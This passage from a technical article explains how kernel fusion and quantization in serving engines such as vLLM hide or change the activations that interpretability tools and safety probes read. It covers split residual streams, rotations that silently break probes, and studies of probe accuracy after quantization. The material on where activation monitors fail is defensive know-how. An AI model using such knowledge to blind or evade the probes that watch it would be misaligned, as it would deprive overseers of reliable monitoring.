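| Activation function and quantization | Neurons in 16 bits | Conditional | 1–4% |
| Attention and quantization | Head outputs in 16 bits | Off | 3–7% |
| All-reduce and normalisation | Complete output of the attention or MLP block | On for several Hopper or Blackwell GPUs and small batches | 5–20% |
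| Query and key normalisation and rotation | Normalised queries and keys before rotation | Off | 2–3% |

The first two passes are conditional, but the 16-bit vector usually disappears whether or not vLLM applies them. vLLM applies them only where the model uses a hand-written kernel for at least one of the operations. Elsewhere, the compiler merges the operations itself and produces faster code, so an operator who turns off only the pass may not get the vector back. *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM* (Govedič, Zou and colleagues) explains that the passes became partly obsolete once vLLM had a version of quantization that the compiler could merge. For models in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, vLLM always uses a hand-written quantization kernel, so the activation pass applies and the neurons reach memory only as 4-bit codes.

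Merging attention with quantization would make more work for a tool, because the head outputs $z$ would reach memory only in 8 or 4 bits. To recover the unquantized values, the tool would have to recompute attention from the queries, keys and values, because no neighbouring buffer lets it rebuild them with less computation. This affects probes on individual heads and the method of removing a single attention link by correcting $z$. The pass that merges them is off by default. For the latent attention used in DeepSeek's models, turning it on currently does not hide these values, because the engine still writes the output to an intermediate buffer and quantizes it in a separate step.

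The list changes quickly. In October 2026, vLLM's documentation also included two passes that rearrange the communication between GPUs, but by late November both had been removed. Engineers also add fusions for individual models. For example, vLLM reached a high speed with MiniMax-M2.5 using a fusion that merges the normalisation of queries and keys across four GPUs. An operator who needs to know which values a particular server stores has to inspect its compiled program.

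### Several GPUs and the missing block output

The all-reduce fusion is on by default, and it removes a value even when the model isn't quantized. Large models often run with tensor parallelism, where each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix. At the end of an attention or MLP block, each GPU has only a partial result. An operation called all-reduce adds the partial results to get the block's output and gives every GPU a copy. Without fusion, each GPU writes this output to memory, and the next kernel adds it to the residual stream and normalises the result.

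The fused kernel does all this in one pass. In vLLM's source code for models that run without the compiler, the kernel writes the new residual stream into the buffer that held the partial result and the normalised vector into a second buffer. The complete attention or MLP output is never in memory. A hook on the block's output captures a tensor of the right shape, but it contains only one GPU's share.

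A tool can recover the block's output by adding up the shares from all the GPUs, which repeats the communication, or by subtracting the old residual stream from the new one. Subtraction takes little compute but is inaccurate when the block changes the residual stream only slightly. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, can represent only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. If an entry is 100 and the block adds 1.2, the engine stores 101, and the subtraction gives 1.0.

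vLLM uses the fused kernel only up to a certain amount of data, 64 megabytes by default for two Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. For a residual vector with 8,192 entries in 16 bits, the limit is about 4,000 tokens per step. The same server can therefore store the complete block output while it processes a large batch of prompts and stop storing it once it generates answers.

The fused kernel can also quantize the normalised vector. FlashInfer, the library that supplies the kernel to vLLM, makes the new residual stream, the normalised vector and the quantized vector separate optional outputs, so the calling program determines which are written to memory. Modular's *allreduce_residual_rmsnorm* describes a similar kernel in that company's engine. This kernel keeps the data in the chip's registers from the all-reduce to the end of the normalisation.

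The 16-bit vector can remain available after fusion if another part of the program also uses it. For example, vLLM's *allreduce_rms_fusion* has a special variant for DeepSeek-V3.2 that returns the normalised vector in BF16 as well as the FP8 codes, because another part of the model needs it. A monitoring hook that is visible to the compiler has much the same effect, because the compiled program then has to write the value for the hook to read.

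### Whole blocks in one kernel

Hand-written kernels can also fuse operations across matrix multiplications, which the compiler cannot do. Modular's *mega_ffn* describes a kernel for mixture-of-experts models that performs the first matrix multiplication, the nonlinear function, the quantization and the second matrix multiplication in a single launch. No hook can run between these steps. Even if the kernel temporarily stores the quantized neurons in main memory, another program has no safe moment to read them. *FlashDMoE* (Aimuyo, Oh and Singh, 2025) goes further by combining the experts' computation and the communication between GPUs in one kernel.

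In such a system, a tool can read the MLP block's input vector and combined output, but to read one expert's neurons it has to repeat that expert's first multiplication. Govedič and colleagues mention an experimental compiler that would turn the model's entire forward pass into one kernel. Ordinary hooks could not then attach anywhere inside the model, including at the residual stream.

### A residual stream in two halves

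Fusion also explains the split residual stream that Khatri found in vLLM's Llama-type models. In vLLM's source code, the addition of a block's output to the residual stream belongs to the next normalisation kernel. After the MLP has run, the next normalisation is in the following layer, so the current layer returns a pair of tensors, $(m, r)$. Here $m$ is the MLP output and $r$ is the residual stream as it stood before the MLP. The vector a probe expects is

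$$h = m + r .$$

A naive hook reads only $m$, so its error is $r$, which contains everything that the earlier layers and the current attention block have written. Khatri puts the relative error at order one, meaning that the error is about as large as the vector itself. A hook that reads the second element, $r$, gets the residual stream from half a layer earlier, which is closer but still wrong for a probe trained after the MLP.

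The addition also has to happen before the next layer runs, and the result has to go in a new buffer. The next layer's fused kernel typically overwrites both tensors, replacing $r$ with the sum and $m$ with the normalised vector. If a tool keeps only references to the tensors and adds them later, it adds the normalised vector to a residual stream that is already complete. Writing the sum into $m$ corrupts the model's computation, because the next layer adds $r$ again and continues with $m + 2r$. Khatri's Undercurrent therefore computes the sum in a separate buffer as soon as the layer finishes.

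In vLLM, GPT-2's layers return a single tensor, so a tool that passes its tests on GPT-2 can still fail on Llama. Khatri's release test covers both by building a tiny random model of each type and generating text from the same prompt in Hugging Face's library and in vLLM. It then compares the residual vectors token by token at the first and last layers. They must agree to within one part in a thousand, and a probe reading $m$ would be far outside that tolerance. Undercurrent passed, and it stops with an error if a layer returns anything other than a single tensor or this pair. The test used 32-bit numbers, so it checks that the tool reads the right value but doesn't measure how much that value changes in a 16-bit or 8-bit deployment.

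*VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, ran into the same split, and its hook edits the sum of the two tensors. An edit that depends on the activation requires this sum, though adding a fixed steering vector doesn't. For example, to remove a unit direction $\hat v$ from the residual stream, the tool replaces $h$ with $h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$. If it applies this formula to $m$ alone, the component of $r$ along $\hat v$ stays in the residual stream.

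With tensor parallelism, adding $r$ to the first element of the pair may not give the full residual stream. If a model leaves the all-reduce after the MLP to the next layer's fused kernel, that element is only one GPU's share of $m$, so the sum lacks the other GPUs' contributions. Khatri has validated Undercurrent only with a single worker, and a check stops it from running with several unless the operator overrides it.

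### How a hook can change the output

A hook that only copies a value should not change the model's output. Yu and colleagues tested this for their capture tool, DMI-Lib, by running Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM and comparing the output for each hook point with that of a run without hooks. In BF16, hooks on the queries and keys changed the output, while hooks on the residual stream, values, head outputs, attention output, MLP and logits left it bit-identical. In 32-bit precision, no hook changed the output.

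Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra rounding that a hook can cause. Fused kernels usually compute in 32 bits on the chip and round to 16 bits only when they write to memory. If a hook reads a value from the middle of a fused operation, the program has to stop there, round the value to BF16, write it to memory and load it again. When the model runs in 32 bits, the value can be written to memory without rounding.

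They don't say which fusion the hooks break, but it is probably the one involving the rotation. Qwen3 normalises and rotates queries and keys before attention, but not values. Suppose two entries of a normalised query are 1.0035 and −1.0035, and the rotation multiplies them by 0.6 and −0.8 and adds the results. A fused kernel gets 1.4049 and stores it as 1.40625, the nearest BF16 number. With a hook before the rotation, the entries are first rounded to 1 and −1, so the result is 1.4, which the kernel stores as 1.3984.

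Less fusion means more rounding. *Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency*, from the documentation of a Huawei compiler, explains that separate operators round at every boundary, while a fused block rounds only at its edges. The eager 16-bit run that researchers treat as the reference can therefore be less precise than the fused model in production. *Sol-H3* (2026), a project to speed up the MiniMax-H3 model, found that fusions that only rearrange data give identical bits, but fusions that do arithmetic can change them.

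Fusing operations can increase numerical error, though it doesn't always. The PyTorch developer discussion *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful* describes a case where a compiler computes the same intermediate values in two kernels to avoid storing them, and the error grows. If the two copies round differently, the deployed model has no single correct value for a hook to read.

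The test by Yu and colleagues used an unquantized model, so its reassuring results may not carry over to FP8. In BF16, the neurons pass through main memory anyway, so a hook that copies them there doesn't disrupt the computation. In FP8, the same hook sits between the activation function and the quantization, which the engine would otherwise merge. The value may then be rounded twice, first to BF16 and then to FP8. For example, with a scale of one, 1 and 1.125 are neighbouring numbers in a common FP8 format. Rounded directly, 1.064 becomes 1.125. Rounded to BF16 first, it becomes 1.0625, exactly halfway, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 1. If the values are spread evenly, the extra rounding changes the result for about one in 32. Some fused kernels may already round to 16 bits before they quantize, in which case the hook would make no difference, so an operator has to test the particular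 engine.

### What counts as observing the deployed model

If the hooks stay in the production server, they record values from the same computation that produces users' answers, although adding them slightly changes the deployed model.

An auditor who adds hooks to record activations and then removes them has observed a slightly different program from the one that runs without hooks. DMI-Lib requires users to switch off vLLM's cache of compiled code, according to its software page, ProjectDMX's *DMI*, so the engine compiles a new program with the hooks in it. Undercurrent changes the program more, because its vLLM version works only in eager execution, without the compiled fusions and CUDA graphs that a production server normally uses.

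The auditor can check how much the hooks affect the output by running the same prompts in the same batches with and without them and comparing the logits bit by bit. If the logits match, the hooks probably didn't change the computation, at least for those prompts and batch sizes. If they differ, the size of the difference matters more than its existence. One rounding to BF16 changes a number by at most 0.4%, much less than the error from reading $m$ instead of $h$. Such a change is unlikely to matter for a probe's average accuracy over thousands of texts, but it can matter when an auditor wants to explain a single answer. Two candidate tokens may have nearly equal logits, and the hooked model may pick the other one, which changes the text that follows.

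## What does quantization do to the numbers a tool reads?

Quantization changes the values themselves, while fusion determines which values reach main memory. Quantization always rounds some values, and many methods also rescale or rotate the activations beforehand to reduce the rounding error. A rounded activation usually stays close to the original, but a rotated one can have very different values even though it holds the same information, so a probe that isn't adjusted for the rotation computes a meaningless score.

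### Rounding with a shared scale

The simplest method is symmetric round-to-nearest quantization. The numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ share one scale $\Delta$, and each becomes an integer code $c_i$ of $N$ bits:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max_i |x_i|}{2^{N-1}-1}, \qquad c_i = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x_i}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \hat x_i = \Delta\, c_i .$$

The software stores the codes and the scale, and their product $\hat x_i$ is the closest a tool can get to $x_i$. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for 8 bits, where the codes run from −127 to 127. With 4 bits, they run from −7 to 7.

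Quantizing the vector (0.02, −0.11, 0.35, 6.0) to 4 bits uses a scale of 6.0/7 = 0.857. Dividing by the scale gives 0.02, −0.13, 0.41 and 7. The first three round to zero, and multiplying back by the scale gives (0, 0, 0, 6.0). Without the 6.0, the scale would be 0.05 and the other three values would become (0, −0.10, 0.35). The error in each number is at most half the scale, which is set by the value with the largest magnitude.

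### Outlier channels

Real activations often resemble this vector. In large models, a few channels (positions in the activation vector) hold far larger values than the rest. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) counted about 150,000 of these outliers per text in models with 6.7 billion parameters, all in six channels. The outliers made up about 0.1% of the values. Setting them to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600–1,000%, whereas removing the same number of random values raised it by about 0.1%.

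Xiao and colleagues found activation outliers about 100 times larger than most other values, in the same channels for every token. A channel whose values reach only a hundredth of the maximum can use two or three of the 256 levels that 8 bits provide. OPT-66B, an older model from Meta, scored 69.5% on four language tasks in 16 bits. With 8-bit activations, it scored 32.9% using one scale per token and 69.4% using one scale per channel.

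Giving each channel its own scale would therefore solve the problem, but fast matrix hardware can't use such scales. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum over channels. A token's scale multiplies the whole sum, so it can be applied after the sum is computed, but a channel's scale multiplies only one term and would have to be applied during the sum. Dettmers and colleagues instead multiplied the outlier channels separately in 16 bits. A tool attached to such a system has to collect the outlier channels, which are the most important, from a different matrix than the rest.

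Newer models still have outliers. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked them through training in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*. The outliers moved between channels early in training and later stayed in a small fixed set of channels. The largest often appeared in the last few layers.

### Formats in current use

INT8 and INT4 use the evenly spaced codes described above. FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats, whose representable numbers are close together near zero and further apart at larger magnitudes. The common FP8 variant, E4M3, has four exponent bits, three fraction bits and a maximum value of 448. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

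FP4 has so few values that it needs a separate scale for every small block of numbers. The *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023), a standard backed by the main chip makers, defines MXFP4 with blocks of 32 and scales that are powers of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025), each block has an FP8 scale, and a 32-bit scale for the whole tensor keeps the block scales within FP8's range. Including the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

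| Format | Which values become zero | The example vector after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| INT4 | Below 7.1% of the largest | (0, 0, 0, 6.0) |
| INT8 | Below 0.4% of the largest | (0, −0.094, 0.331, 6.0) |
| FP8 (E4M3) | Below 0.0002% of the largest | (0.020, −0.107, 0.348, 6.0) |
| MXFP4 | Below 3.1–6.3% of the block's largest | (0, 0, 0.5, 6.0) |
| NVFP4 | Below 4.2% of the block's largest | (0, 0, 0.5, 6.0) |

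The table's figures are based on a scale that maps the largest value to the top of the format's range, except for MXFP4, where the scale follows the standard's basic rule. FP8 handles outliers well because its rounding error is at most about 6% of each number, except very near zero. In the 4-bit formats, an outlier can damage only the values in its own block. A 4,096-entry residual vector has 256 NVFP4 blocks, so if six outlier channels fall in six different blocks, the other 250 are unaffected.

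The two 4-bit formats give the same result here only because both can represent the last entry, 6.0, exactly. If that entry were 7.0, MXFP4's basic rule would still choose a scale of 1 and reduce the entry to 6. Nvidia's engineers recommend rounding such scales up, which avoids the reduction but doubles the spacing between the values the format can represent. NVFP4 can choose a scale close to 7/6 and store 7.0 almost exactly.

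### What stays readable

Weight-only quantization affects a tool least. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) describes these methods as storing each weight in a few bits and converting it back before the computation, which runs in higher precision. Every activation therefore stays in 16 bits, and a hook can read it as before. The activation values still change, because each matrix multiplication uses slightly different weights and the differences carry over from layer to layer.

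Weight-and-activation quantization also rounds the inputs to the matrix multiplications. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *QATFactory* that the 4-bit version unlocks the speed of FP4 hardware but introduces errors into both factors of every multiplication. The results are in higher precision, as in the FP8 version of Qwen3 described earlier, so the residual stream usually stays in 16 bits. Nvidia's engineers list BF16 or FP32 outputs even for FP4 inputs.

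When fusion leaves only the NVFP4 version of an input in memory, a tool needs three tensors to read it: the 4-bit codes, the FP8 block scales and the 32-bit tensor scale.

The scales may change from step to step. Xiao and colleagues distinguish static scales, which the operator fixes in advance using sample texts, from dynamic scales, which the software computes from the current activations. With dynamic scales, the code 5 can stand for different values in two consecutive tokens, so a tool that logs codes must also log the scales. In one setting they tested, the software computes a single dynamic scale for the whole tensor. In a serving engine, that tensor holds tokens from many users, so an outlier activation from one user's text changes how the engine rounds the activations from everyone else's. An auditor who reruns one prompt alone then gets slightly different numbers.

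The operator can also quantize the KV cache, with or without either of these schemes. vLLM rounds keys and values to FP8 before storing them. A hook can copy the 16-bit versions between the multiplication that produces them and the write to the cache, but afterwards only the rounded ones remain. If a later request reuses the cached start of a prompt, the engine doesn't recompute the 16-bit keys and values for those tokens, so a hook can't copy them during that request.

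| | Residual stream | Inputs to matrix multiplications | Keys and values of earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-only quantization | 16-bit | 16-bit | 16-bit |
| Weight-and-activation quantization | Usually 16-bit | 8-bit or 4-bit codes, sometimes with a 16-bit original | 16-bit |
| Quantized KV cache added to either | No change | No change | 8-bit or 4-bit codes |

The cache's scales are worth checking before a tool relies on its contents. Without calibration, vLLM sets them all to 1.0, so a key entry above 448 is stored as 448 and one below about 0.001 becomes zero. Nvidia's *FP8 KV Cache* describes a calibrated version for Nvidia's own inference software. That version sets each layer's scales by dividing the largest value seen in sample texts by 448.

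A tool can't count on finding a 16-bit copy of the cache. Attention can use the FP8 codes directly and apply the scales to its results, because a scale shared by all the terms of a sum can be factored out of the sum. AWS's documentation for Amazon's AI chips gives this as the reason the software need not convert the full cache first. The tool then has to convert the codes itself. The head outputs are less of a problem, and Nvidia's software always produces them in 16 bits. An operator who needs accurate keys in certain layers can exempt those layers from quantization. vLLM added an option for this, partly for speed and partly because some layers tolerate quantization badly.

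### Moving scale factors between activations and weights

SmoothQuant reduces outliers before rounding by dividing each channel of the activations by a factor $s_j$ and multiplying the matching row of the weight matrix by the same factor. If $X$ holds one token per row, then

$$XW = \big(X\,\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}\big)\big(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W\big), \qquad s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}} .$$

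The product is unchanged, but the activations are easier to round. The setting $\alpha = 0.5$, which worked for most of the models Xiao and colleagues tested, gives each channel's activations and weights the same maximum. For example, if a channel's activations reach 64 and its weights reach 0.25, then $s_j = 8/0.5 = 16$, and both reach 4 after scaling.

The quantization software builds the division into the preceding operation, so it adds no computation at run time. For the inputs to the attention and MLP blocks, this operation is the normalisation, whose learned weights $\gamma_j$ become $\gamma_j/s_j$. The residual stream keeps its original scale, so most probes are unaffected. In the normalised vector, each channel is too small or too large by a fixed factor, and a channel that used to dominate may look ordinary. Multiplying channel $j$ by $s_j$ corrects this. Anyone who has the original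 model can calculate $s_j$ by dividing the old normalisation weight by the new one.

Weight-only methods can have the same effect. *QUAD* (Hu, Chen et al., 2025) lists both AWQ, a popular method for 4-bit weights, and SmoothQuant as methods that rescale channels. An operator therefore can't assume that activations mean what they did before quantization just because they are still in 16 bits.

### Rotating the residual stream

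QuaRot and *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) deal with outliers by multiplying the residual vector by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which satisfies $RR^\top = I$. The matrix rotates or reflects the vector without changing its length and spreads large entries over many channels. This operation is unrelated to the position-dependent rotation of queries and keys.

The quantization software first merges the weights of each normalisation into the matrices that follow it, which leaves only a division by the vector's length. A rotation doesn't affect the length, so normalising $xR$ gives the normalised $x$ times $R$. The software then multiplies the embedding table, and every matrix that writes to the residual stream, by $R$ on the right. It multiplies every matrix that reads from the stream by $R^\top$ on the left. Each reading matrix then undoes the rotation:

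$$(xR)(R^\top W) = xW .$$

The queries, keys, values, neurons and model output are unchanged, apart from rounding. The residual stream, the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and the normalised vectors are in new coordinates. The new weights replace the old ones, so the model has no extra parameters or operations.

The four-entry example shows the benefit. A Hadamard matrix is an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same size, and for four channels one version is

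$$H = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotation turns (0.02, −0.11, 0.35, 6.0) into (3.13, −2.76, −3.22, 2.89). Quantizing the result to 4 bits gives a scale of 0.46 and the codes 7, −6, −7 and 6. Rotating the rounded vector back gives (0, 0, 0.46, 5.98). The outlier is slightly off, but the third entry no longer rounds to zero, and the sum of squared errors falls from 0.135 to 0.025.

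Liu and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the activations in LLaMA-2 7B, an older Meta model. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and rises with the size and frequency of outliers. It exceeded 200 in many of the model's layers and fell to about 3 after a random rotation. However, the accuracy of the 4-bit model varied by up to 13 percentage points across 100 random rotations, so SpinQuant learns $R$ from 800 text samples, while QuaRot uses a randomised Hadamard matrix.

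### Moving a probe into the new coordinates

Suppose a probe has the weights $w = (0, 0, 1, 0)$, so it reads the third entry of the example vector and gets 0.35. Applied to the rotated vector, it gets −3.22. The probe has to rotate too. Its new weights are $wH = (0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$, and their product with the rotated vector is again 0.35. This works for any orthogonal matrix and any linear probe:

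$$(xR)\cdot(wR) = x R R^\top w^\top = x \cdot w .$$

The probe's bias stays the same. A steering vector $v$ becomes $vR$. In a sparse autoencoder, the same rotation applies to every encoder and decoder direction and to the decoder's bias, but not to the encoder's bias.

Without this correction, the probe computes $(xR)\cdot w = x\cdot(wR^\top)$, so it measures the component of $x$ along $wR^\top$ instead of $w$. If $R$ is random and the residual vector has 4,096 entries, the cosine between the two directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so the probe is effectively using a random direction. The operator sees no sign of the error, because the vector has the right shape and norm, and its entries are plausible.

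The correction requires $R$. Whoever quantized the model has $R$ or can regenerate it, but someone who downloads the finished model may not find it stored separately, because the software has merged it into the weights. If the original model is available, a researcher can recover $R$ from the two embedding tables with an ordinary least-squares fit, because the new table is the old one times $R$ and each table has far more rows than the residual vector has entries. Rounding of the new table would add a small error. Without the original model, a researcher can still train a new probe on the rotated activations, and that probe needs no correction. Findings about individual residual channels are harder to carry over, because every new channel mixes many old ones.

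### One model, two coordinate systems

These rotations are available in production software. Red Hat's *Supported model compression workflows* lists SmoothQuant and SpinQuant among the methods in LLM Compressor, a toolkit that prepares models for vLLM.

Poolside, a company that builds coding models, used the toolkit for Laguna XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model with 33.4 billion parameters and 40 layers. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three quantized versions. The FP8 and INT4 versions use SpinQuant's rotation of the residual stream, but the NVFP4 version doesn't. A probe trained on the BF16 model would therefore need the same rotation to work on the FP8 and INT4 versions.

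The INT4 version quantizes only the weights, so its activations stay in 16 bits, but an uncorrected probe still can't read them. The NVFP4 version keeps the original coordinates, but Poolside retrained its MLP weights to make the final outputs match those of the higher-precision model. That objective doesn't require the intermediate activations to match, so they may have changed in ways that no rotation can undo.

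Poolside skipped the rotation for NVFP4 because the retraining was enough. Rotation may also help less in that format. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) reports that with plain rounding, rotations improve the accuracy of MXFP4 but reduce that of NVFP4. NVFP4's small blocks already limit how many values an outlier affects, and its precise scales preserve the largest value in each block. A rotation removes this second advantage by spreading that value's error over the block.

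The example vector shows how this can happen. Without rotation, FP4 rounds it to (0, 0, 0.5, 6.0), with a total squared error of 0.035. After the Hadamard rotation, all four entries lie in the upper half of the range, where FP4 has no values between 4 and 6. They all round to ±3.22, and rotating back gives (0, 0, 0, 6.44), with a total squared error of 0.33.

### Rotations inside the blocks

SpinQuant defines three more rotations, and each affects different tools.

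| Rotation | What it changes | How the model applies it |
|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | Residual stream and block outputs | Merged into the weights |
| $R_2$ | Values and head outputs $z$ | Merged into the weights |
| $R_3$ | Queries and keys | Computed for each token |
| $R_4$ | Neurons, just before the last MLP matrix | Computed for each token |

The software can't merge $R_3$ into the weights because the model applies a position-dependent rotation after the query and key matrices and before computing the attention scores. It can't merge the first half of $R_4$ because the neurons' values come out of a nonlinear function. The model applies $R_3$ and the first half of $R_4$ while it runs, using Hadamard matrices, which have a fast multiplication algorithm.

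$R_3$ doesn't change the attention scores, because rotating a query and a key together preserves their dot product. But a tool that recomputes the attention pattern must take both vectors from before the rotation or both from after it. Combining a query saved before $R_3$ with a cached key from after it gives a wrong score. According to vLLM's *Attention Quantization in LLM Compressor*, the engine doesn't yet fully support $R_3$, so few vLLM users will encounter this problem for now.

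With $R_4$, the vector that enters the last MLP matrix no longer has one neuron per entry. A tool for studying single neurons has to read their values before the Hadamard step or recompute them from the gate and up vectors.

Some methods keep the change of coordinates local. In the QuIP-style transforms that Red Hat (2025) describes for LLM Compressor, the software transforms a layer's weights and applies the inverse to the layer's output, so the values between layers stay in the original coordinates. QUAD instead changes both the coordinates and the width of the residual vector, adding entries to hold the outliers in full precision. A probe built for the original model then fails with a size-mismatch error, which is easy to notice.

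### Tools that read weights

Some interpretability methods examine the weights themselves, for example to see which tokens a neuron makes more likely. In a quantized model, a tool that does this has to unpack the codes and apply the scales and, in some formats, an offset called a zero point. This gives the tool the rounded weights that the deployed model uses, but it can't recover the original weights from them.

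Unpacking all the weights to BF16 at once removes the memory saving, but a tool can avoid this by unpacking one matrix at a time. If the quantization software merged a rotation or scale factors into the weights, the unpacked matrices contain those as well.

### Tools that need gradients

Gradient-based attribution uses the derivative of the output with respect to each token or activation to estimate how much that token or activation contributed. Computing these derivatives requires a backward pass through the entire model. In Nvidia's description of training, a linear layer involves one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two more to compute gradients for the activations and the weights. Inference has no backward pass, so many inference kernels implement only the forward multiplication, and the engine doesn't keep the activations needed for the other two. An operator therefore generally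 can't run gradient-based attribution on the served model.

With weight-only quantization, only missing software prevents a tool from computing gradients. The rounded weights are constants, so the derivative with respect to the activations exists, and the tool can backpropagate through a layer by multiplying the gradient by the transpose of the unpacked weight matrix. It should transpose the weights the model uses rather than quantize them again for the backward pass. Nvidia's engineers warn that quantizing a matrix in blocks along its rows can round it differently than quantizing it in blocks along its columns, in which case the gradient belongs to a slightly different function from the one the model computes.

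If the model also rounds activations, the derivative itself is of little use. Rounding is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. In the INT4 example, raising the third entry from 0.35 to 0.40 changes nothing, while raising it to 0.45 makes the rounded value jump from 0 to 0.857. With a dynamic scale, the largest entry does have a nonzero derivative because it sets the scale, so exact gradients through such a layer would attribute the entire effect to that outlier.

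Training software gets around this with the straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward pass but computes gradients in the backward pass as if it hadn't. QATFactory, the training framework by Xu and colleagues, uses this technique. It simulates the rounding of the deployment format but multiplies in BF16, so it can compute gradients for an NVFP4 model even on an H100, which has no FP4 hardware. An attribution tool could do the same, but its gradients would be approximate and would come from a simulation of the deployed model.

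Developers who need gradients from a model in use divide the work in a similar way. During Laguna's reinforcement learning, an inference engine built on vLLM generated the text with an FP8 cache, and a separate BF16 trainer computed the gradients.

An operator can measure the deployed model directly by changing an activation with a hook and observing how the output responds, which requires only forward passes. The change has to be large enough that rounding doesn't erase it, and each activation needs its own run, whereas one backward pass computes gradients for all of them.

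## Do probes trained at full precision still work on a quantized model?

After ordinary 8-bit or 4-bit quantization, a linear probe trained at full precision usually ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as reliably as before. The direct evidence comes from models of two to seven billion parameters whose residual streams kept their original coordinates. Much less is known about whether the original alarm threshold still works, and a monitor that ranks prompts correctly can still raise far more or fewer alarms than its operator intended.

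### Frozen probes on quantized models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in BF16 and applied them unchanged to modified versions of the same models. The probes served as four monitors, which detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that merely sound unsafe. Each probe's input was the residual stream at the prompt's last token, at one of six layers. For every monitor and layer, Duan trained five probes on different 85% samples of the training data.

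Five of the twelve modifications were forms of quantization: INT8 and NF4 (a 4-bit weight format) from the bitsandbytes library, the 4-bit weight methods GPTQ and AWQ, and 8-bit weights and activations in the style of SmoothQuant. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to them. Duan trained three LoRA adapters, tested each both as an add-on and merged into the weights, and trained a fourth on an NF4 model, a combination known as QLoRA.

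Duan measured the change in AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Each table cell covers one probe on one modified model.

| Modification | Cells | Median change in AUC | Cells that lost 0.05 or more | Cells that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
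| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Of the 840 quantization cells, 16 (1.9%) lost 0.05 or more. At any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07, the share stays below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning.

The 840 cells are far from independent, though, because they come from seven quantized models, two of Gemma and five of Qwen, and the five probes for each monitor and layer share most of their training data. Duan calculated the confidence interval for the 1.9% (1.2% to 3.1%) as if the cells were independent, so it is too narrow.

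Smaller checks on Llama models are consistent with Duan's results. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), the separation between harmful and harmless content in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 5.67 standard deviations at FP16 to 5.42 at INT4, the largest change for any concept tested. *DECK* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between the last-layer vectors of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at FP16 and NF4. A high cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself. Tsatsos points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) that a few coordinates with very large values dominate it, so it can hide changes in all the others.

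### Fine-tuning on top of quantization

QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on top of an NF4 model, so its activations contain both the rounding error and the adapter's changes. Duan attributes most of the damage to the adapter. Quantization methods are designed to reproduce the original model's outputs, which tends to keep the activations close to their original values. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce different outputs, without that constraint on the activations. The monitored property can still mostly be read from the activations, since probes retrained on the modified model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC across 42 cells.

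Duan also concludes that an adapter does more harm on a quantized base (QLoRA) than on a BF16 one (LoRA). The table is weak evidence for this because the QLoRA row covers only a safety adapter, while the LoRA rows average over safety, privacy and general adapters. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained both kinds of adapter on the same refusal data, with 256 and 512 examples. On Qwen2.5-3B, standard probes lost 9.3 and 9.8 points (hundredths) of AUC with QLoRA, and 9.7 and 8.0 with LoRA. On the 7B model, they lost 4.8 and 5.8 with QLoRA, and 8.1 and 5.1 with LoRA. Neither method was consistently worse, so the fine-tuning seems to matter much more than the precision of the base.

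Some quantized releases also involve training, as Poolside's NVFP4 version of Laguna did. Such models fall between Duan's two groups, so the low failure rate for plain quantization may not apply to them.

### Realigning activations without labels

A stale probe can often be repaired without new labels. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the original and the modified model and collects pairs of activations, $h$ and $h'$, at the probe's layer. The next step is to fit a matrix $A$ so that $Ah'$ is as close as possible to $h$. The old probe then scores $Ah'$:

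$$w^\top (A h') + b = (A^\top w)^\top h' + b .$$

The right-hand side shows that the operator can build the correction into the probe's weights, so it adds no computation at run time. The operator needs the original model only once, to produce the pairs.

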